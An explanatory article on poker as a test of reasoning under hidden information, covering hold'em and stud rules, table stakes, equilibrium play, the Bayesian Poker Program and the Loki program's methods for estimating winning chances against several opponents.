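# Poker with several opponents and table stakes as a test of reasoning under hidden information

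## The rules of poker and what each player cannot see

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best cards while some of those cards stay hidden. A player can win by showing the best cards at the end, or by betting until everybody else gives up. Weak cards can therefore win money, and a bet that tries to win with them is a bluff. Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, poker players have to act without knowing facts that already affect the result. Game theorists call any game with this property a game of imperfect information.

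No-limit Texas hold'em is the most common form of poker, and people play it most often at tables of six, according to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player games, and noted that every breakthrough in computer poker before 2019 had involved only two players. Each additional opponent adds hidden cards, and because players can freely choose how much to bet, a bet could mean many more things.

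### One hand of six-player hold'em

In poker, "hand" means both a player's cards and one complete deal, from the first forced bet to the award of the money. The deal below is invented and follows the rules Brown and Sandholm used in their experiments.

Each player starts with $10,000 in chips, called a stack. Before any cards are dealt, Player 1 must put $50, the small blind, into the middle, and Player 2 must put in $100, the big blind. The money in the middle is the pot. Each player then receives two private cards, face down.

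Player 3 acts first. A player can fold, which means giving up the deal and any money already put in; call, which means matching the highest contribution so far; or raise, which means putting in more than anyone else has. A player with nothing to match can check, which means staying in without adding money. The first raise of a round must be at least $100, and each later raise must be at least as large as the one before it. The round ends when everyone still in has acted and contributed the same amount.

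Suppose Player 3 folds and Player 4, with the ace of hearts and the king of diamonds, raises to $300. That is $200 more than the big blind, so the next raise must be to at least $500. Player 5 folds. Player 6 calls with the king and jack of clubs, Player 1 folds and loses the $50, and Player 2 adds $200 to stay in. The pot now holds $950.

The next three cards, called the flop, are community cards, dealt face up for every player to use. They are the king of spades, the eight of hearts and the three of spades. From here on, the lowest-numbered player still in the hand acts first. Player 2 checks, Player 4 bets $500, Player 6 calls and Player 2 folds, which leaves two players and a pot of $1,950. The fourth community card, the turn, is the two of diamonds, and both players check. The fifth, the river, is the eight of clubs. Player 4 bets $1,200 and Player 6 calls.

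Now both players show their cards. At this showdown, each makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones. *Division 13*, the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' casino rules for poker, ranks the hands from highest to lowest: straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit), four of a kind, full house (three of one rank and two of another), flush (five of one suit), straight (five consecutive ranks), three of a kind, two pair, one pair and no pair. Here both players have two pair, kings and eights, so the fifth card decides the winner. Player 4's ace beats Player 6's jack and wins the pot of $4,350, of which $2,000 was Player 4's own money. If Player 6 had folded on the river, Player 4 would have won without showing any cards.

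After each deal, everyone's position moves by one place, so all six players take turns paying the blinds and acting last. Acting last is an advantage because the others have already revealed a little about their cards. Brown and Sandholm also reset every stack to $10,000 before each deal so that they could treat each deal as a separate sample.

### Five-card stud

Stud poker has no shared cards. Under the Department of Internal Affairs' rules, each player pays an equal forced bet, the ante, and receives one card face down and one face up. The player with the lowest visible card must open the betting. Each player then receives three more cards face up, one at a time, with a round of betting after each. In these rounds, the player with the best visible hand acts first.

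In the last round of five-card stud, each opponent has one hidden card. With two players at the table, each sees nine cards, so the opponent's hidden card must be one of the other 43. A hold'em player on the river sees only seven, and an opponent's two private cards could be any of 990 pairs. Stud players have to remember more, though. If two queens lay face up in front of players who have since folded, nobody else can be hiding them, and a player who forgets this will overestimate the chance that an opponent showing the third queen has the fourth one hidden.

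### How much a player can bet

In limit poker every bet and raise has a set size, and the rules restrict the number of raises. The New Zealand rules allow three raises per round, or any number once only two players remain. In no-limit poker a player may bet any amount from the minimum up to their whole stack.

This freedom makes the game much larger. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ points at which a player must make a decision in heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em. For the no-limit game with stacks of $20,000 and bets in whole dollars, Brown and Sandholm (2017) give a figure of $10^{161}$.

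Even in no-limit poker, the rule of table stakes limits how much a player can bet. Players can bet only the chips they had on the table, in plain view, when the deal began. They cannot add money during the hand or pocket chips to protect them. PokerZone's *Poker Rules* names table stakes as the only restriction on the size of a no-limit bet. When the turn card came in the example, Player 4 had $9,200 left and could have bet all of it, but no more.

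The rule also protects players who are short of chips. A player who faces a bet larger than their stack can still call by putting in all their chips, and is then all-in. The South Dakota Legislature's *Table stakes* (1989), a gaming regulation, provides that the excess either goes back to the bettor or starts a side pot, a separate pot for the players who can match the larger bet. There can be any number of side pots. The all-in player makes no further decisions but can still win the main pot at the showdown, while the others keep betting for the side pot. A player who bets $5,000 therefore risks only $400 against an opponent with $400 left, but may risk the full $5,000 against another opponent in the same deal.

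### What a player can know

Game theorists use the term "information set" for a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker, a much smaller game than hold'em, has two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the only possible bet is one more chip. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two situations form one information set. Bowling and colleagues use this example and count 12 information sets in the whole game. Information sets in hold'em are far bigger, because before the flop even a single opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards.

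A strategy gives the probability of each available action at every information set. These probabilities must be the same throughout an information set because players cannot act on a difference they cannot see. For example, a player holding the queen cannot plan to call when the opponent has the jack and fold when the opponent has the king.

The other player's actions do give something away, however. Suppose that the first player in Kuhn poker always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bets with the jack one time in three, as a bluff. The second player holds the queen and sees a bet. Beforehand the jack and the king were equally likely. Now the probability of the king is

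$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

and that of the jack is one quarter. A probability distribution of this kind, over the cards that a player might hold given how that player has acted, is a range.

Working out a range in a real game is harder than the example suggests, because it requires knowing the bettor's strategy. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe the difficulty as recursive. What a bet reveals depends on what the bettor thinks the opponent knows, which depends on what the opponent's own bets have revealed. Player 6 in the hold'em example could reasonably infer a strong hand, such as ace-king, from a raise followed by two large bets. Player 4, knowing this, might make the same bets with a weak hand.

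A range allows a player to estimate a winning probability, the chance that a hand will be best if all the remaining players reach the showdown. In the example, suppose both players' cards had been face up at the turn, with one card to come. Of the 44 cards left, only the three other jacks would have put Player 6 ahead, so Player 4's winning probability was 41/44, or about 93%. Neither player could see the other's cards, so each had to average over all the hands in the other's range. Even an exact winning probability would not be enough to decide what to do, because it leaves out the chance that a bet makes someone fold and the money still to be bet.

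### Equilibrium and the guarantee for two players

A game is zero-sum if all the players' winnings and losses add up to zero. Poker among friends is zero-sum, but casino poker usually isn't, because the house takes a fee (5% to 10% of the sums bet, under one method in the New Zealand rules). Researchers generally study the game without a fee.

Good play in such a game often has to be random, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard illustration. Let a win count as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, rock earns

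$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 0$$

on average, and the same goes for paper and scissors. If both players choose in this way, neither can do better by changing. A set of strategies with this property, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium. Always playing rock would also break even against the random player, but it is not part of an equilibrium, because an opponent who noticed could switch to paper and win every time.

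The bluffs in the Kuhn poker example follow the same logic. If the player with the queen folds, the loss is one chip. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, so the average loss is also one chip, and neither response is better than the other. The player with the queen should always fold if the first player bluffed less often, and always call if the first player bluffed more often.

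In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats with the opponent does not lose on average, no matter what the opponent does. Let $v$ be the dealer's average winnings when both players follow an equilibrium. By definition, the opponent cannot average more than $-v$ by switching strategies. Since one player's losses are the other's winnings, the dealer averages at least $v$ against any strategy. By the same argument, the player in the other seat averages at least $-v$. The two amounts cancel when the players alternate seats.

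The condition about seats matters because, in heads-up limit hold'em, a perfect player who never got to be the dealer would lose steadily to another perfect player. Bowling and colleagues calculated that $v$ for this game lies between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per deal (mbb/game), in the dealer's favour. Professionals regard 50 mbb/game as a sizeable margin. The guarantee also fails with a third player at the table, because one opponent's mistake can benefit the other opponent.

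In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will not lose on average, but will not win on average either. An equilibrium player can do better in poker. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish between choosing an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent and choosing sound actions with the wrong frequency. Rock-paper-scissors allows only errors of frequency, which an equilibrium player does not punish. Poker also allows many losing actions, such as folding a hand that should call, and an equilibrium player profits from these without having to notice them.

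Programs have used this guarantee to master the heads-up game. Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, plays limit hold'em so close to equilibrium that a perfect opponent could gain only 0.986 mbb/game from it. Someone who played 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell that from zero. No one can compute the corresponding figure for a full no-limit strategy, so the evidence there comes from matches. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack beat a pool of 33 professionals by 492 mbb/game over 44,852 deals in late 2016, though only 11 of them finished the 3,000 deals asked of them. Brown and Sandholm objected that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up play. Their own program, Libratus, beat four heads-up specialists by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 deals in January 2017, a more convincing result despite the smaller margin. Provost and colleagues report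 that in 2022 GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium as it plays, beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred deals, or 194 mbb/game.

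## Computing the chance of winning against one opponent

The programs that mastered heads-up hold'em searched for equilibrium strategies. An older approach is to estimate the hand's probability of winning, compare it with the price of staying in, and act on the difference. *Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013), first presented in 1999, describes the Bayesian Poker Program (BPP), which does this in five-card stud with one opponent and fixed bets.

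A program can estimate its chance of winning by dealing out the unseen cards thousands of times and counting how often it wins. Korb and colleagues used such a program as a test opponent. Its estimates don't depend on the betting, so they are the same against an opponent who has raised three times as against one who has only called. BPP's estimates use the opponent's betting as well as the cards.

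### The network and its hand types

BPP represents a deal as a Bayesian network with seven nodes. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, and each arrow between nodes shows a direct dependence. Tables of conditional probabilities give the strength of each dependence.

| Node | What it stands for | When BPP can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| BPP Current | The type of hand BPP holds now | Always |
| BPP Final | The type BPP will hold after five cards | After the last card |
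| OPP Upcards | The type formed by the opponent's face-up cards | Always |
| OPP Action | Whether the opponent passed or called, or else bet or raised | Once the opponent has acted |
| OPP Current | The opponent's type now, including the hidden card | Only at a showdown |
| OPP Final | The opponent's type after five cards | Only at a showdown |
| BPP Win | Whether BPP's final hand beats the opponent's | Only at a showdown |

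The arrows run from each player's final hand to that player's current hand, and from the opponent's current hand to the upcards and the action. Arrows also run from both final hands to BPP Win. Bayes' rule lets the program reason along an arrow in either direction, so an arrow can run from the final hand to the current one even though the current hand comes first in time. The program uses four such networks, one for each round of betting, because a two-card hand and a five-card hand need different tables.

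An early version, which Jitnah built in 1993, sorted hands into the nine categories of the standard ranking and played like a weak amateur. It treated all hands without a pair as equal, so it bet too much on middling hands and too little on those with an ace. Korb and colleagues split these hands into five types by their highest card: nine or lower, ten or jack, queen, king, and ace. They split single pairs in the same way and left the other seven categories whole, which makes 17 types. They could have split the hands further, but every extra type adds to the calculation, and full houses alone come in 156 values.

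Two sets of tables depend only on the deck. They give the probability of each current type for a given final type, and of each type of upcards for a given current type. Korb and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having a computer deal 10 million hands. The tables for the opponent's actions depend on the opponent. BPP started with aggressive and passive play equally likely for any hand, and adjusted these probabilities whenever a showdown revealed the opponent's hand.

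### From evidence to a winning probability

Let $F$ be the opponent's final type, $C$ the current type, $U$ the upcards and $A$ the action. Given what BPP can see, the probability of each final type is

$$P(F \mid U, A) \propto P(F) \sum_{C} P(C \mid F)\, P(U \mid C)\, P(A \mid C)$$

where the sum runs over every current type the opponent might have, and the sign $\propto$ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. BPP works out the probabilities of its own final types in the same way from its current hand. It then takes every pair of final types, multiplies their two probabilities together, and adds up the products for the pairs in which it wins. When both players have the same type, BPP counts a fraction of the product, because either of them could have the higher cards.

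A simplified example shows how much the action can matter. Suppose all the cards are out and BPP has a pair of queens. The opponent shows a king, a nine, a six and a three of mixed suits, so only a hidden king beats BPP. If BPP has no king itself, three of the 43 unseen cards are kings, and BPP's winning probability is 40/43, or 93%. Now the opponent bets. Suppose this opponent bets 90% of the time with a pair of kings and 30% of the time with anything less (both figures are invented). The winning probability falls to

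$$\frac{40 \times 0.3}{40 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.9} = \frac{12}{14.7} \approx 82\%$$

BPP gets such figures from its tables of types instead of counting individual cards, which makes them somewhat less accurate. If one of BPP's other cards were a king, only two kings would be left and the correct answer would rise to 87%. BPP would give the same answer in both cases because it does not use its own cards to estimate the opponent's hand.

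### The calling threshold

Whether a given winning probability justifies a call depends on the price. Let $c$ be the current pot, $k$ the cost of staying in until the showdown and $n$ the number of players, and suppose that every player pays the same $k$. A caller who wins gains the current pot and everyone else's future payments, $c + (n-1)k$. A caller who loses is down by $k$. Folding neither wins nor costs anything more, so calling and folding are equally good when

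$$p\,\bigl(c + (n-1)k\bigr) = (1-p)\,k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{k}{c + nk}$$

Korb and colleagues took this threshold from *Winning Poker Systems*, a 1974 book by Zadeh, and found a mistake in it. A player who is deciding whether to call must be facing a bet, and the bettor's money is already in the pot. The formula counts that money once in $c$ and again among the future payments. With one opponent and bets of one unit, the corrected threshold is

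$$\theta = \frac{k}{c + 2k - 1}$$

Suppose the pot in the last round is 6 units, including the opponent's bet of 1. The original formula gives a threshold of 1/8. The corrected one gives 1/7, which is right because the caller pays 1 for a chance to win 6. In the hold'em deal described earlier, Player 6 paid $1,200 on the river for a share in a final pot of $4,350, so by the same reasoning Player 6 needed to win at least 27.6% of the time.

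With more players, the correction depends on how many have already matched the bet. Korb and colleagues suggest assuming that the caller sits halfway between the bettor and the last player to act, so half the opponents have paid. If the betting unit is $u$, this subtracts $(n-1)u/2$ from the denominator of the original formula. They also point out that the formula leaves out players who put in more money and then fold before the showdown, which cannot happen with a single opponent.

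### Betting curves and bluffs

A player who always bets above the threshold and always folds below it is easy to read. BPP therefore chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on $d$, the winning probability minus $\theta$. Three formulas, the betting curves, give a weight to each action:

$$\text{bet or raise: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-8(d-f_b)}} \qquad \text{fold: } \frac{1}{1+e^{8(d+f_f)}} \qquad \text{call: } \frac{e^{-20(d+f_c)^2}}{2}$$

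Dividing each weight by the sum of all three turns the weights into probabilities. The constants $f_b$, $f_f$ and $f_c$ shift the curves left or right. When all three constants are zero, the program bets, calls and folds a third of the time each with a hand exactly at the threshold. With a hand 20 percentage points above the threshold, it bets 68% of the time, calls 18% and folds 14%. Moving the betting curve to the left makes the program more aggressive, and moving the folding curve to the right makes it more cautious.

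Each of the four rounds has its own three constants. Korb and colleagues searched for good values of all 12 by testing random variations against a rule-based program. Luck in the cards made every trial noisy, so they were not sure they had found the best values. The search left the calling curve too far to the left. They took this as a sign that the search had compensated for an overestimate of $\theta$, which probably arose because BPP could only estimate the cost of reaching the showdown.

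The curves add the most randomness where the decision is close. Bluffs also have to happen where the normal decision is clear, so BPP bluffs outright in the last round with a probability of 5%. Korb and colleagues kept this rate low because the curves already produce some bets with weak hands, but they did not derive the value. In equilibrium play, the rate would depend on the size of the pot relative to the bet. In the Kuhn poker example, bluffs make up a quarter of the first player's bets, which matches the threshold for a caller who pays 1 chip to win 3. That threshold falls as the pot grows relative to the bet, but BPP's rate stays at 5%.

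BPP also bets the same way whether its best cards are face up or hidden. Korb and colleagues regarded this as a weakness and proposed separate curves for the two situations. A player whose strong cards are face up has nothing to hide and should make the opponent pay for every further card, but a big bet from a player with a hidden ace may scare off an opponent who would have paid more later.

### How well BPP played stud

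The program that only counted cards used the same threshold and curves as BPP, so the match compared their ways of estimating the probability of winning. BPP won clearly ($t = 15.8$, where values above about 2.6 would be rare by luck alone). The counting program used the exact cards in view, while BPP used 17 coarse types, so the information in the betting must have helped BPP more than the lost precision hurt it.

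BPP also beat the rule-based program ($t = 7.84$), which followed maxims such as usually folding a hand that already loses to the opponent's visible cards. This result is weaker evidence because Korb and colleagues had used the same program to tune the betting curves. Against people who accepted an invitation to play over the internet, BPP's results did not differ significantly from breaking even. One experienced amateur finished 63 betting units ahead after about 450 deals, or 0.14 units per deal.

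BPP was supposed to improve as it learned an opponent's habits. Korb and colleagues compared its first 200 deals against each opponent with its last 200, and found a significant difference only against the counting program. They blamed the simplicity of the opponent model, which cannot represent bluffing as such.

The data may also have been part of the problem. BPP learned only from showdowns, and Korb and colleagues acknowledged that this probably biased its tables, but they did not work out how. For example, an opponent might hold a weak hand 100 times in the last round, betting 40 times and passing 60 times. If BPP folds to half the bets and always passes in reply to a pass, it will see the hand after only 20 of the bets but after all 60 passes. It will then estimate that this opponent bets weak hands 25% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

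Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) showed in *Bayes' Bluff* how to learn from folded hands as well. They consider many strategies the opponent might be using and calculate the probability of the observed actions under each. After a showdown, they multiply the probabilities of the opponent's actions given the cards shown. After a fold, they add up that product over every hand the opponent could have held. In the example with the pair of queens, suppose BPP folds to the bet and never sees the hidden card. The chance of a bet was 14.7/43, or 34%, under the invented strategy above, and 2.7/43, or 6%, for an opponent who bets only with the pair of kings. The bet is therefore evidence for the first strategy, by a ratio of more than five to one.

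Southey and colleagues tested this on Leduc hold'em, a two-player game with a six-card deck, in matches of 200 deals. Their programs won more than Vexbot, a program that learned from frequencies, when the opponents used strategies drawn from those the researchers had assumed possible. They acknowledged that this was the most favorable test for their method. In full limit hold'em, the two approaches performed about equally. The small game also showed how learning from frequencies can fail. Vexbot could come to treat an opponent as always having the winning hand, start folding, and so never see the cards that would have corrected this error.

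### BPP at Texas hold'em

The Monash team later converted BPP to Texas hold'em and entered it in the computer poker competitions of 2006 and 2007, according to Monash University's *FIT1016 & FIT2044 Advanced Project* (2008), a page for students joining the work. The new version still played limit poker against one opponent.

*The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, reports the 2006 results. Over 40,000 deals, BPP lost to Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry, by 0.72 small bets per deal, or 723 mbb/game, since a small bet equals the big blind in this game. A player who folded every hand would have lost at most 750 mbb/game. BPP also lost to BluffBot by 527 mbb/game, but it beat the weakest entrant, Teddy, by 1,168, nearly three times Hyperborean's margin against Teddy, and finished third of four. In the other tournament, which had a stronger field without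 Teddy, BPP lost all three of its matches by more than 500 mbb/game.

BPP did no better the following year, when it came 16th of 17 in one event and 14th of 15 in the other, according to Rubin's doctoral thesis on computer poker. Hyperborean and GS2, the Carnegie Mellon program that beat BPP in the second tournament of 2006, both drew on earlier work on approximating equilibrium strategies. The competitions don't show which part of BPP caused its losses, but they show that a method competitive with amateurs at stud could lose heavily to programs of this kind.

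### What more players or larger bets would break

BPP's network treats the two players' final hands as independent, although a card in one hand cannot be in the other. Against one opponent, this assumption changed the computed chance of winning in the pair-of-queens example by about five percentage points. Korb and colleagues planned to add an arrow between the final hands. They expected such links to matter more with several opponents, because each opponent's hidden cards also limit what the others can hold.

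The network also makes the opponent's action depend only on the opponent's own hand. BPP treats a bet as the same evidence about that hand whether BPP is showing a pair of aces or nothing, though few players would bet into a visible pair of aces unless they had a strong hand or were bluffing. With more players at the table, a bet also depends on what the others are showing, what they have already done and how many of them have yet to act. For the two-player game, Korb and colleagues planned to let BPP's upcards influence the action node and to add a node for bluffing. They also wanted to join the four networks into one, so that the betting in one round would affect the next.

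BPP sorts every action except folding into two classes, passive and aggressive. Checking when there is no bet to call therefore counts the same as calling a third raise. This is tolerable when bet sizes are fixed, but in no-limit poker the aggressive class would include both a minimum bet and a bet of the whole stack.

Computing the threshold $\theta$ requires a guess at $k$, and fixed bets limit the range of that guess. Suppose BPP faces a bet of 1 in the second-to-last round, with 5 units in the pot. If nobody bets in the last round, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is 17%. A single bet in that round raises the threshold to 25%, and a bet with three raises takes it to 36%. If the opponent could bet 100 units instead, staying in to the end would require a winning probability of 49%. The formula assumes that BPP pays all the way to the showdown, although it could call now and fold later.

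As future work, Korb and colleagues planned for BPP to face several opponents and to play for table stakes, which they called "a much more severe test environment than fixed-size betting". They were mainly concerned with precision. BPP sorts hands into 17 types, with a pair of threes and a pair of fours in the same type, and they warned that this confusion could be fatal under table stakes. If BPP estimates its chance of winning at 50% when it is really 40%, calling 1 unit to win 6 is still profitable on average. But calling 100 units to win 105 loses 18 units on average, where the 50% estimate implies a gain of 2.5.

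## Computing the chance of beating several hidden hands

BPP ignored the way one player's cards limit what another can hold. A program facing several opponents could in principle account for this by checking every combination of hidden cards, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

### How fast the combinations multiply

On the river in hold'em, one opponent could hold any of 990 two-card hands from the 45 unseen cards. For each of these, a second opponent could hold any two of the other 43 cards, and so on for each further opponent.

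| Opponents | Pairs the last opponent could hold | Combinations in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 |
| 2 | 903 | 893,970 |
| 3 | 820 | 733,055,400 |
| 4 | 741 | about $5.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 5 | 666 | about $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ |

A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would finish the three-opponent case in under a second but need more than four days for five opponents. If all five had the same range, it would not matter which of them held which hand, and the computer could divide the work by 120. But opponents who have acted differently have different ranges, so this shortcut is usually unavailable.

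Before the flop, the program also has to account for the community cards. Against one opponent, there are 2,097,572,400 ways to deal the opponent's hand and the five community cards. Michon (2013), in *Poker 102*, checked and tabulated complete counts of these outcomes for all 169 types of starting hand. A pair of aces wins 84.93% of the time and ties 0.54%. Against five opponents, there are about $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ outcomes, and the same computer would need about 24,000 years to count them.

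### Multiplying the separate chances

The obvious shortcut is to work out the chance of beating each opponent separately and multiply. If a player beats opponent $i$ with probability $p_i$, the estimated chance of beating all $n$ of them is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

or $p^n$ if the chances are all the same. This product rule is exact only if the comparisons are independent, so that beating one opponent tells the player nothing about the next. In poker they are not independent, for two reasons.

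One source of error in the product rule is card removal, which means that a card in one player's hand cannot be in another's. Suppose a player on the river holds two clubs and exactly three of the community cards are clubs. Eight clubs are unseen, and a random opponent holds two of them with probability 28/990, or 2.83%. By the product rule, the chance that none of five opponents has a flush is $0.9717^5$, or 86.6%. Michon's exact figure is 86.3%. The product rule is slightly too high because an opponent who does not have two clubs leaves more clubs for the others.

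Multiplying the chances of beating each opponent gives the wrong chance of beating them all, partly because every comparison involves the player's own hand. Suppose three people each draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest wins. Each has an even chance of beating any one rival, so multiplying gives a one in four chance of beating both. The correct chance is one in three, since each person is equally likely to have the highest number. Someone who has beaten one rival probably has a high number, and so will beat the second two thirds of the time. With five rivals, the correct chance is 1/6, or 16.7%, but multiplying gives 1/32, or 3.1%.

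This error disappears once the player's number is known. A player with the number $x$ beats each rival with probability $x$ and both with probability $x^2$, exactly as the product rule says. The one third comes from averaging $x^2$ over all the numbers the player might have drawn:

$$\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

Let $q$ be a hold'em player's chance of beating one random hand, given the player's two cards and all five community cards. Before the river, $q$ is unknown because it depends on cards still to come. Ignoring card removal, the chance of beating $n$ random hands is the average of $q^n$ over all the ways those cards might fall. The product rule instead averages $q$ first and then raises the result to the power $n$, which gives an answer that is never larger and usually smaller.

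The size of the error depends on how much $q$ varies. Suppose one hand always ends up with a 50% chance against a random opponent, while another becomes unbeatable half the time and worthless otherwise. Both win half the time against one opponent, but against five, the first wins about 3% of the time and the second still wins 50%.

Falletta and Woodcock, in *A simulation study of Texas Hold 'em poker*, point out that the shared cards can make the players' results depend strongly on one another. If the five community cards form a royal flush, the highest straight flush, everyone has the same hand regardless of their private cards. In their simulations, a seven and a five of the same suit win outright 22.33% of the time against three random hands. The product rule would give only 6.9%, the cube of the 40.98% that Michon gives against one random hand.

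### How starting hands fare against five opponents

Poker Railbird's *Preflop Hand Equity By Number Of Players* (2026) lists the average share of the pot that each type of starting hand wins against one to nine random hands when everyone stays in until the showdown. A two-way tie therefore counts as half a win. The last column below applies the product rule to the one-opponent figures.

| Starting hand | One opponent | Five opponents | Product rule for five |
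|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of aces | 85.3% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Pair of fives | 60.3% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Jack-ten, same suit | 57.5% | 24.7% | 6.3% |
| Seven-two, different suits | 34.6% | 8.6% | 0.5% |

Michon's exact counts give aces 85.2% against one opponent, so the table's figure is about a tenth of a point too high. That error is far too small to explain the four-point gap against five opponents. Caro's *Anatomy of today's hold 'em hand* gives aces 35% against eight random hands, which agrees with Poker Railbird's 34.7%, while the product rule gives 28%.

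The product rule's error is small for aces, which are usually ahead whatever community cards come, and much larger for weak hands. A seven and a two win about 17 times as often as the rule predicts. When they win, the community cards have usually given them a strong hand, such as two pair or three of a kind, which tends to beat several opponents at once.

An error of this size can reverse a decision. If six players with equal stacks all go all-in before the flop, each puts in a sixth of the pot, so a hand breaks even if it wins 16.7% of the time. The jack-ten wins 24.7% of the time and is well worth playing, but a program using the product rule would estimate its chance at 6.3% and fold.

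No choice of power would fix this, because the ranking of hands also changes with the number of opponents. The pair of fives does better than the jack-ten against one opponent and worse against five. A pair of fives often beats a single random hand without improving, but one of five opponents will usually make a higher pair. The jack-ten makes more straights and flushes, which beat nearly all opposing hands. Michon notes a similar change among the weakest hands, where three-two in different suits is the worst starting hand with up to four players and seven-two is the worst with five or more. Any formula that uses only the one-opponent figure, and rises as that figure rises, will get some of these comparisons wrong.

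### Loki's hand-strength calculation

The University of Alberta developed the program Loki in the late 1990s to play limit hold'em, usually at tables of eight to ten. Loki played against people on the internet, so it had to estimate its chances against several opponents during play. *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes how it did so after the flop.

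In their example, Loki holds the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs, and the flop is the three of hearts, the four of clubs and the jack of hearts. There are 47 unseen cards and so 1,081 hands that an opponent could hold. Of these, 444 are better than Loki's, nine are equal and 628 are worse. Counting ties as half, the hand strength is

$$HS = \frac{628 + 4.5}{1081} = 0.585$$

This is the chance of being ahead of one random hand before any more cards come. For five opponents, Loki raised it to the fifth power and got 0.069.

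The first version of Loki used the same weights for every opponent. A later version kept a separate table for each opponent, giving every possible hand a weight that changed with that opponent's actions. *Multi-Player Considerations*, part of Papp's (1998) thesis on the program, sets out the exact calculation for this version. For every combination of hands the opponents could hold, the program would multiply the hands' weights and check whether Loki was ahead of them all. Each extra opponent makes this about 1,000 times more work, and Papp judged it already infeasible with three opponents.

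Papp (1998) compared two methods that take less computation. The first, the product rule, uses a separate hand strength for each opponent. The second, described in *The Field Array*, combines all the opponents into a single average opponent. Loki scaled the opponents' tables of weights to make them comparable, averaged them into one table, the field array, and calculated a single hand strength from it. It then raised that hand strength to the power of the number of opponents.

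Averaging adds its own error. Suppose Loki is ahead of one opponent with probability 90% and of another with probability 50%. The product rule gives a 45% chance of being ahead of both, while squaring the average, 70%, gives 49%. The squared average is never smaller than the product, and the gap widens as the two probabilities move further apart.

Papp compared both methods with the exact calculation in situations from games against people. The product rule was off by an average of 0.307 percentage points with two opponents and 0.502 with three, and never by more than 2.19. The field array's average errors were 0.671 points with two opponents and 0.751 with three, and its largest were 5.79 and 4.15. It was off by more than two points in 59 of 888 two-opponent cases and 20 of 390 three-opponent cases. The estimates were usually slightly too high, as expected from the flush example and the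 effect of averaging.

Loki used the field array anyway, because it was faster and easier to fit into the rest of the program. Papp argued that other parts of Loki made larger errors. That is plausible for two or three opponents, but testing four took too much computation, and the product rule's average error grew by more than half from two opponents to three.

### When cards are still to come

These errors are much smaller than the ones for starting hands because Papp tested current hand strength. Loki's cards and the community cards on the table were fixed, so whether Loki was ahead of a given hand did not depend on cards still to be dealt, and card removal was the product rule's only source of error. The tests do not show how large the error could be in estimating who will win after the remaining cards are dealt, because those comparisons all depend on the same future cards.

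Loki handled those cards with a separate figure, the positive potential ($P_{pot}$), which is the chance that a hand now behind will end up ahead. For the ace-queen it was 20.8% against one opponent with two cards to come, and 10.8% looking only one card ahead. Loki combined this with the hand strength for $n$ opponents, $HS_n$, to decide when to bet:

$$EHS = HS_n + (1 - HS_n) \times P_{pot}$$

The number of opponents affects $HS_n$ but not $P_{pot}$. Papp explains in another section of the thesis, also titled *Multi-Player Considerations* (1998), that there was "no easy reduction" of the potential to a figure for several opponents. Loki therefore calculated the potential against the field array as if there were only one opponent.

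Papp expected this to be too optimistic in most cases. Suppose a player holds the four of diamonds and the five of clubs, and the flop is the six of hearts, the three of diamonds and the ten of hearts. The four twos and four sevens complete a straight, but the two and seven of hearts also complete a flush for anyone holding two hearts. A single random opponent holds two hearts 5% of the time, while at least one of five does 24% of the time, so those two cards are worth less against more opponents.

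More opponents can also help a player who needs a low card. If the flop is low except for a king and the opponents probably hold high cards, each extra opponent leaves fewer high cards in the deck, so the next card is more likely to be one the player needs.

Billings and colleagues give an example in which the missing adjustment could change Loki's decision. Loki has the ace-queen and checks. One opponent bets, two call and a fourth raises, so Loki has to pay \$20 to stay in a pot of \$175. Calling would cost 20/195, or 10.3%, of the resulting pot. Loki's potential with one card to come is 10.8%, so it calls. But that 10.8% is the chance of overtaking one opponent with a random hand, and four opponents have just put money in. If the true chance were even one percentage point lower, Loki would have to fold under its own rule.

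### Random sampling

The usual remedy is to simulate: deal out the unseen cards many times and count the wins, as one of BPP's test opponents did. Each simulated game uses a single deck and a single set of community cards, so it accounts for both card removal and the shared cards without any special formula. If the true winning probability is $p$ and the program simulates $N$ games, the typical error is

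$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For aces against five opponents, 10,000 games give a standard error of half a percentage point. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

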